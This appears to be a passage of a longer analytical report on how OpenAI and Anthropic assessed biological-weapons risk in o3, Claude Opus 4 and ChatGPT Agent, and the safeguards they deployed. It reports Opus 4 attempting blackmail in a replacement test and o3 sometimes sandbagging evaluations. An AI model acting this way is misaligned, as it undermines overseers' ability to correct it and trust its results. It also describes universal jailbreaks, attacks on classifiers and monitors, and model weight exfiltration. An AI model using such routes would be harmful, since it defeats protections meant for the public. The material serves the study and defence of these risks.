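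If a model reaches High, OpenAI must prepare a Safeguards Report before release. The report describes the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. To show that misuse is under control, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

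This replaced a method that OpenAI now called flawed. Under version 1, the company reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards and looked for a lower score. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was inadequate, because users can get around a model's refusals. He also welcomed new rules on the risk that a misaligned model might cause harm inside the company, but he complained that OpenAI never says in version 2 how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any dangerous model, he argued. Mowshowitz doubted that the listed safeguards would hold for long if a model was well above High.

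The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk for everyone, so its own safeguards can then prevent less of that risk.

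Stein-Perlman approved of the clause, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but he did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival. Mowshowitz saw the sense in it but feared that OpenAI could use it as an excuse, especially if the rival was well behind. A rival's model that barely reaches High does not make a much more capable model safe to release. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the other company and suggested that a trusted third party check the comparison. The clause did not apply to o3, since OpenAI rated the model below High.

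### The warning about deep research

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that used an early version of o3 to search the web and write reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated deep research Medium for CBRN weapons under version 1. The card warned that several biology tests showed OpenAI's models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI expected its models to gain this ability in the near future, which would raise their rating to High.

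It did not say which tests had prompted the warning. One candidate is BioLP-Bench, on which o1 had scored slightly below the expert average. Every OpenAI model from o3-mini onwards beat that average. Deep research also scored up to 72% on the tacit-knowledge questions, where an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. But the best score on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA was 28%, below the median expert's 42%.

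OpenAI also consulted experts from Signature Science, who tried to design new biological threats with a version of deep research that had no safety training. They found it better than o1 at connecting separate pieces of knowledge, but none of the 31 scenarios reached High. A second group of experts thought that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" by the model. This somewhat supports a rating below High, although the group had used the model only a little. Their wording also doesn't rule out that the model could fully enable an unusually able novice, or that partial help could be enough.

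In the biology sections for deep research and o3, OpenAI did not repeat its argument from o1's card about hands-on laboratory skill. If it still believed that a lack of this skill would reliably stop novices, the warning would have made little sense, because improved written advice would not bring them closer to success.

OpenAI responded to its own warning by investing more in safeguards and harder tests. It also urged others to prepare, for example by improving physical security for materials that could help someone make a biological weapon. For o3, it added a monitor that reasons about possible biological and chemical risks and can block the model's responses. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to obtain dangerous biological answers and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI then simulated the monitor on these conversations, the monitor missed four and caught the other 98.7%.

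That is a good result on a difficult set, but the simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those. Because o3 was rated below High, OpenAI did not have to prepare a Safeguards Report or judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### o3's results

OpenAI had listed ten chemical and biological tests for o1. For o3 it listed four, none of which had experts working with the model. It no longer listed the expert comparisons, the week-long study with biologists, the scenarios for new weapons, or BioLP-Bench, on which recent models had overtaken the experts. The human scores OpenAI used for comparison had also changed.

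| Test | o3's result | Human scores in o3's card | Human scores in o1's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of an attack | Helpful-only version above 20% on every stage | None cited | None cited |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average | Average 40% | None cited |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Helpful-only version with browsing above the median expert; all versions below the consensus | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
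| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the consensus | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 57%, consensus 80% |

OpenAI did not explain why the ProtocolQA consensus score had fallen from 57% to 54%, although it described the same 108 questions and the same number of scientists. The change does not affect the result, because no version of o3 reached either figure. On tacit knowledge, OpenAI replaced the median expert with a stronger one who scored 63%, and still only o3-mini scored lower.

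On the long-form questions, the o1 models had done poorly on developing the idea for an attack, whereas the helpful-only o3 could bring together information on all five stages. OpenAI wrote that the test was nearing saturation, the point at which models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI did not explain what a score of 20% meant or how a person would have scored. The versions OpenAI planned to release refused all the questions on operational planning.

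The virology questions could not rule out a High rating either. All the models beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low in 2024. GPT-4o scored about 41%, according to o1's card. Beating the average therefore did not distinguish a Low model from one that OpenAI thought was nearly High.

ProtocolQA had been the best evidence that o1 was less capable than an experienced scientist. In February the highest score on it was 28%, and by April one version of o3 had scored above 42%. That version could browse the web, and OpenAI noted that online discussion of the published questions might have helped it. This may explain some of the gain, but browsing had added only one percentage point to deep research's score.

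OpenAI never released this helpful-only version, but the result still counts because, under OpenAI's framework, tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In the week after o3's release, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test with university researchers. It measures whether a model can help when a virology experiment goes wrong. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has happened so far, then asks for the most likely problem.

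SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the researchers built the test. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The researchers then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 included an image.

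Virologists then answered questions matched to their specialities and averaged 22.1% even with internet access, according to the summary *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, puts o1 in the 89th percentile and reports that GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts. OpenAI's own virology questions also came from SecureBio, but the human average on them was 40%, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

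Each correct answer represents what several virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that the human scores were low because individual experts are worse than expected at finding that consensus, while models have absorbed it from their training data. The researchers also found a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differed from the official ones, so some of the official answers may be wrong. o3's score suggests that it could give the kind of advice a laboratory worker might seek from several specialised colleagues, but it does not mean that o3 was twice as good a virologist as the experts.

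Giving advice of this kind is closer to coaching a novice than answering ordinary exam questions is, but the questions assume that somebody has already set up the experiment and noticed the relevant details. A novice might leave out an important detail or be unable to follow good advice. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that manuals, tutorials and the same AI models can help people get far enough to run into the problems in the questions. The test covers standard techniques and leaves out some especially hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the text-only questions to test a later model, describes the result as a measure of relevant virology knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

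Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott drew a much stronger conclusion. They argued that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had previously had such skills, while hundreds of millions of people could now get them from AI, so the risk had grown by orders of magnitude. Their conclusion depends on users being able to turn good advice into successful experiments, which the test did not measure. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether they used language models in their own work. All of them said no, though nearly all expected large gains from a model that could match them on such problems.

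GPT-4o also beat the median virologist on this test, which is another reason for caution. If that were enough for a High rating, OpenAI should have rated GPT-4o High in 2024. Maybe it should have, but it is more likely that the test measures one important part of the task and a novice would still face other obstacles.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were more convincing about how companies set their thresholds. They warned that a company might regard a real virologist as "not concerning enough" for scoring below the best models. ProtocolQA has the same problem, because a model that falls short of the experts' consensus might still coach a novice well.

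Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the researchers had sent their results to the leading AI companies months before publication. OpenAI told him that it had released o3 with new safeguards against biological risks, and cited the monitor's 98.7%. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that voluntary action by the most responsible companies was not enough and that models should have to pass an evaluation before release.

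### Whether o3 was below High

OpenAI had some good reasons not to rate o3 High. All its evidence came from written tests rather than laboratory work. Experts who had tried deep research did not think it would fully enable the average novice. Nobody had published a laboratory trial in which novices succeeded because of a model like o3.

But these reasons only show that OpenAI lacked proof of High ability. To show that o3 was below High, OpenAI needed a rule-out test that o3 clearly failed, and none of the four tests met that condition. o3 scored above the human average in virology and the 80th-percentile expert in tacit knowledge, and its strongest version scored above the median expert on ProtocolQA. It fell short only of the consensus scores, which are much higher than a useful tutor would need to reach.

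OpenAI did not publish the indicative thresholds for its biology tests either, so readers could not check whether o3 had stayed below them. It had given early versions of o3 to the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute for biological testing, but it did not report either institute's results. It also did not describe any check for sandbagging in the biology tests, although Apollo had found that o3 sometimes deliberately underperformed even without a goal in its instructions.

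Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI should add to its test results an estimate of what better elicitation would reveal. Version 2 acknowledges this uncertainty but sets no margin for it. For o3, OpenAI repeated its February warning almost word for word, including the statement that its models were on the cusp of High. Even a modest margin for abilities the tests had missed would probably have raised o3's rating to High.

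The published evidence therefore did not show that o3 had reached High, but it did not rule that out either. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release o3 on that basis. They also gave the Safety Advisory Group the option of a deep dive, and o3's results were a strong case for one. OpenAI did not report a deep dive in biology before releasing o3. Three months after the release, it gave its first High rating in that category, to ChatGPT Agent.

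## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3. The two companies had similarly inconclusive evidence about their models' biological risks. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a tier of safeguards it had never used before. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, its baseline tier.

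Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards only partly because of the test results. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would have stronger protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that would only show up in use.

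The decision was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic cited the RSP's allowance for using a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the RSP also placed the burden of proof on the company, so once the tests failed to settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, Anthropic could avoid that standard only by arguing that the model was still far enough below the threshold. A less cautious company might have made that argument from the same results.

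Anthropic's testers wrote a report on what the models could do, and a separate internal team criticised it before the company decided. The testers examined several checkpoints of each model, including helpful-only ones, and reported the highest score that any checkpoint reached. This largely avoided the problem with o1, whose risk rating was based on a version that OpenAI did not release. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4 before release, but Anthropic did not publish their results.

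### The weapons-planning trial

The most important test was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with extended reasoning and research tools but no safeguards. Two outside companies supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

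The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7 under the same grading scheme. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic had set two limits for uplift based on its threat analysis. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

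This was a sensible reading of such a small trial. The averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8 times, and one or two unusually good or bad plans could change the average by that much.

The upper limit, an uplift of 5 times, was also impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would give an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative sign of significant risk, which was also impossible if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat a result below 5 times as reassuring.

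The trial measured only how well people could plan on paper. Anthropic acknowledged that this is a much weaker guide to real attacks, but applied a similar limit to be conservative. Later trials that put novices in a laboratory give more direct evidence about practical skill.

### The other biology tests

Anthropic's other tests of the ASL-3 threshold gave mixed results.

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
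|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Over 80%; under 50% rules out the ability | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Over 80%; under 50% rules out the ability | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% or more | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |
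| Designing virus DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss | A workable design that several checks miss | Failed | Failed |

The long virology tasks were the strongest evidence that Opus 4 might be dangerous. The model used software tools to design genetic sequences and laboratory procedures for acquiring a virus, and it had to get every part right. It attempted each task five times. On one task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold that Anthropic had set as evidence of the dangerous ability. Most of the gain over Sonnet 3.7 came from designing sequences rather than from writing laboratory procedures, so the gain is weaker evidence that Opus 4 could give a novice the help they would need in the lab.

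Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was different in kind from any model they had tested before.

Some of the other tests could no longer show whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. On laboratory biology, Opus 4 missed the threshold only because it was poor at interpreting figures. It had no search or biology software in that test, so the result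 is weak evidence of a real limit on its abilities.

Anthropic relied on governments to assess risks from the other kinds of weapon. The UK and US institutes analysed chemical risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, had tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. OpenAI had no such help when it tested o1. The agency gave Anthropic only general findings, which Anthropic did not publish.

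### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 was only a little more capable than Sonnet 3.7 in the areas that mattered. Uplift in the planning trial rose from 1.53 times with Sonnet 3.7 to 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. Deloitte's specialists thought Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4.

The case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was weaker than that comparison suggests. Both of Sonnet 4's scores on the long virology tasks were above 50%, in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more testing. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the 80% level, but under the RSP, a lack of proof that a model was dangerous was not enough to justify ASL-2. The planning trial also used an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model.

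Anthropic planned further tests of Sonnet 4, although it did not expect them to change the decision. The decision was probably right, because Sonnet 4 did much worse than Opus 4 on all the most realistic tests. But Anthropic based it on Sonnet 4's similarity to Sonnet 3.7, and a company that approves each model because it is only slightly better than the last could pass a threshold without noticing.

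### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next tier, ASL-4, before it could use ASL-3 for the model. For CBRN weapons, the ASL-4 threshold was the ability to substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, for example by designing a new kind of weapon. Anthropic used three biology tests.

In the first test, the models answered questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 3.7 41%. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, had no human results but expected experts to score about 10%. Anthropic therefore had no score below which it could call a model safe, and it treated the similar scores as only weak evidence against a large increase in ability. It warned that comparing each model with the previous one could hide gradual progress toward a threshold.

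The second test had six computing tasks related to analysing and designing pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the lower limit on four of them. On another task, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 exceeded that limit. Anthropic discounted some high scores because models could find answers in published papers instead of working them out.

Finally, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days seeking help with new weapons from several helpful-only checkpoints. The specialist found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one area, but no more than Sonnet 3.7 had. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from ASL-4.

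That conclusion was plausible, because designing a new weapon for a state is much harder than helping a novice with a known one. But the tests were weaker evidence than the confident wording suggests. One had no agreed threshold for failure, another produced some high scores, and the third depended on one person's judgement.

ASL-4 also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully replace a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The evidence was clearer for this threshold. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, and it had to solve more than half to reach Anthropic's lower warning level. All the researchers surveyed at Anthropic agreed that it could not do a junior colleague's job.

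### Classifiers that read inputs and outputs

Opus 4 already refused many dangerous requests, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model itself was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. The new safeguards therefore worked mainly outside the model.

The ASL-3 safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods of getting a model to answer most questions about a dangerous subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company chose this focus because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The model would be much less useful as a guide if each question required a new trick. When Anthropic first wrote the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them.

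Anthropic's first layer of defence was Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of language models that read what the user writes and what Claude answers, and can stop a dangerous answer while Claude is producing it. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible. It then had a model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers to block only the prohibited uses.

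At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering whether to add some for chemical and nuclear weapons. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described the safeguards as reducing the risk of chemical and nuclear weapons, but that was the aim of the ASL-3 standard as a whole.

Before the release, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average.

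Answers from successful jailbreaks also tended to be less detailed, earning about 69% as many marks for detail across the eight questions as a helpful-only model's answers. Anthropic noted that people probably moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass, so the figure may exaggerate how much a jailbreak weakens the model.

These results were for older classifiers, and the public challenge was about chemistry rather than biology. The classifiers protecting Opus 4 were smaller, and Anthropic had designed them to block fewer harmless requests, which could make them easier to defeat. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and ran automated tests on the near-final system. That system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts to get answers to 25 dangerous biology questions through known jailbreaks. On a set of attacks from an earlier bounty programme, the new system scored 98.3% and the older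 one 93.1%. These results are good evidence that the change had not weakened the defence against known methods, but attackers can invent new ones.

### Monitoring, bounties and rapid repair

Anthropic assumed that people would eventually get past the classifiers, so it also needed ways to detect when they had. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched past conversations for signs of a jailbreak. They could not block an answer, but they had more time to analyse it. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

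Anthropic also paid people between $1,500 and $26,000 to report universal jailbreaks. It calculated that someone who needed 50 hours would earn at most $520 an hour. The company first ran the programme with the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, then extended it to Opus 4. It promised to watch for signs that jailbreaks were worth more to buyers than the reward.

When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak, it could use a language model to write many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. To test this method, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older and a newer half. Training on variations of the older attacks reduced the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Deploying it could take days, and a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

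Faster repair also led the classifier to block more harmless biology questions, with the share blocked in one difficult set rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology could fix this. It also let some organisations use Claude without the classifiers, after checking that they were legitimate, had good security and had followed its rules.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every 5 to 10, or up to 36 to 73 days a year. The periods without one would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs regular advice for months, but would matter much less if the attacker could get a complete plan in one day and work from it. Anthropic considered the one-day scenario less likely but admitted that it was uncertain.

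Whether the safeguards were sufficient also depended on how Anthropic interpreted its RSP, which required measures that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that the rule could also be read as requiring protection against every route, but argued that this would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits. The narrower reading is defensible because no classifier can stop every attack, but Anthropic was interpreting a rule it had written and judging its own compliance.

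### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who stole Opus 4's weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and Anthropic could not undo the theft. The company therefore added more than 100 security controls. Among other things, employees' computers would run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code needed extra review. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the low end of the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to require.

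To access the weights, an employee had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expired automatically. A stolen password or a dishonest employee acting alone should therefore not be enough to get the weights.

A more unusual control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. It exploits the fact that a large model's weights take up a lot of space. If $S$ is the size of the weights and $r$ is the rate at which data can leave, the time needed to copy them out is:

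$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. At 1,000 megabytes per second, an intruder could copy them in about 33 minutes. If the company limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days. An intruder who used a tenth of that limit to avoid standing out from normal traffic would need about 231 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would reduce the 23 days to about 6.

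These numbers are invented, but they show how the limit helps by making a theft take longer, which gives security staff more time to notice and block it. The limit does little to protect smaller secrets, since an intruder could steal 100 megabytes of code in under two minutes even at the lower rate. The limit must also cover every route out, or the intruder can use several at once. Anthropic called its first controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time until undetected theft became very difficult.

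### What the safeguards did not cover

Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 safeguards to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. It also did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, although the classifiers might sometimes block them. The safeguards did not cover harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards gave weaker protection against attackers who needed only a little help or who chose a kind of weapon it had not focused on.

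The security controls covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and government hackers who were not specifically targeting Anthropic. They did not cover state programmes that targeted the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 would not make such capable attackers much more dangerous. This is reasonable if a state keeps the stolen model for itself, but the state could also pass it on or lose control of it.

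### Disputed changes to Anthropic's promises

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) raised a different objection in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Lovely pointed out that Anthropic had promised in its first RSP, in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It had now released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 in the way it had promised.

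A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had changed the meaning of the levels in October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to those thresholds, and that these were still missing.

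Anthropic had dropped the promise in version 2.1 of the RSP, on 31 March 2025. In its changelog, Anthropic explains that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, so preparing a full set of tests for the next level would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. But the summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's public page of policy versions mentions only the new promise (Anthropic, 2026). Lovely found the removal discussed in a marked-up document linked from that page, which supports his complaint that the change was easy to miss.

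One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Even if it had kept its word, the missing tests mattered because Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 and had no clear failing score for its creative biology questions. Better preparation for ASL-4 might have made the decision to rule it out more convincing.

Lovely also quoted the spokesperson as denying that Anthropic could change the RSP whenever it liked. Any change needed the board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process slows changes, but outsiders cannot stop them.

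Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights. In the comments on his article, Lovely called this a more significant retreat than the missing definition of ASL-4.

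Anthropic in effect replied in the changelog, arguing that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It also argued that only a few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affected the total risk.

The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. A public jailbreak seems more likely than a theft by an employee, but Anthropic can repair a jailbreak within days. If an employee published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could use them permanently. Two-person approval still gave some protection against such an employee, so the change weakened Anthropic's commitments more than its actual security. The timing made it look as though the company had lowered the standard to meet it.

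Participants in the bounty programme and other outside testers had also found a few jailbreaks that might work on the new system. Anthropic wrote that most of them produced much poorer information than an unguarded model would, though the quality varied, and that it had effective fixes for all of them. It acknowledged that people might find attacks its current approach could not fix. Anthropic had designed the bounty programme to find such faults in its classifiers before attackers did.

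### The blackmail test and the alignment assessment

The ASL-3 decision concerned people who might misuse Opus 4 or steal it. Anthropic used a separate alignment assessment to examine how the model itself might misbehave. This assessment included Apollo's test of an early version and the blackmail scenario, in which Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail even more often if the emails implied that its replacement had different values. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing decision-makers to plead its case. Anthropic concluded that the model's overall tendency to misbehave was similar to that of earlier models, and that the concerns did not amount to a major new risk. The CBRN classifiers would not have prevented blackmail, since they screened only for information about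 weapons. The security controls were more relevant because Anthropic relied on them to stop a model this capable from copying its weights to another computer.

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of a catastrophe caused by Opus 4 acting against its developers' intentions, together with a review by METR. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for more capable models. The RSP did not require it, because Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold for AI research.

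### ASL-3 in later versions of the policy

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged the model to be below the ASL-4 threshold for AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling out this threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. As with Opus 4, Anthropic took a precaution, this time by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage.

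On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole structure with version 3.0 of the RSP, which it described as an attempt to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

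In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the original ones, and the bounty programme and checks on trusted users continue. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

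The policy no longer lists fixed controls for future levels. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now prefers to describe the argument a company should make about its remaining risk. Anthropic presents much of its own argument in periodic reports, such as its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers both released and unreleased models. This approach can adapt to unexpected risks, but it removes the kind of advance commitment that Lovely had accused Anthropic of abandoning, because the policy no longer defines an ASL-4 for a future model to reach.

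Anthropic continued to look for jailbreaks itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or exceed all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic hoped such a system would help it stay ahead of attackers more capable than those ASL-3 was meant to stop.

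Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause a model even when the policy did not require it. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

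## ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's first High rating for biology

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025 with the company's first High rating for biological and chemical weapons. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose the rating as a precaution.

Anthropic had made much the same decision about Claude Opus 4 eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's framework, required stronger safeguards when tests were inconclusive. OpenAI was therefore stricter with ChatGPT Agent than it had been with o3 in April.

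ChatGPT Agent used a model from the same family as o3. OpenAI built the agent by combining deep research, which does research on the web, with Operator, an earlier tool that used a web browser much as a person does. The agent could also run code and read a user's email or files.

### The June announcement

A month before it rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach that level, though it still placed o3 below it. The company considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. It also wrote that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

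OpenAI also explained how its models would handle "dual-use" biology, which can be used for good or harm. The public would get general explanations but not step-by-step instructions or help with failed lab work. OpenAI had already put early versions of its new safeguards on o3 and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review.

An OpenAI representative said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company needed "near perfection", and that human monitors had to catch whatever the automated systems missed before it caused harm.

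By July, OpenAI already had much of what a High rating required in place, so the rating was easier to adopt than it would have been in April.

### Scores close to o3's

The agent's test results gave little reason for a new rating.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent's result | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of an attack | Above 20% on every stage | o3 with browsing also scored above 20% on every stage |
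| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average of 40% | No higher |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below the median expert (42%) | Higher |
| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) | In the same range |
| Hacking challenges | Similar at all three levels of difficulty | Slightly better on university-level challenges, slightly worse on the others |
| Attacks on two simulated networks | Solved neither without partial solution code | The same |

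The ProtocolQA results include a correction to o3's earlier score. In April, a helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing had scored 43%, just above the median expert. This had been one of the most worrying results for o3, but the score fell below the median expert's after OpenAI did more to remove answers that the model might have found online. The agent now had the highest score of any model.

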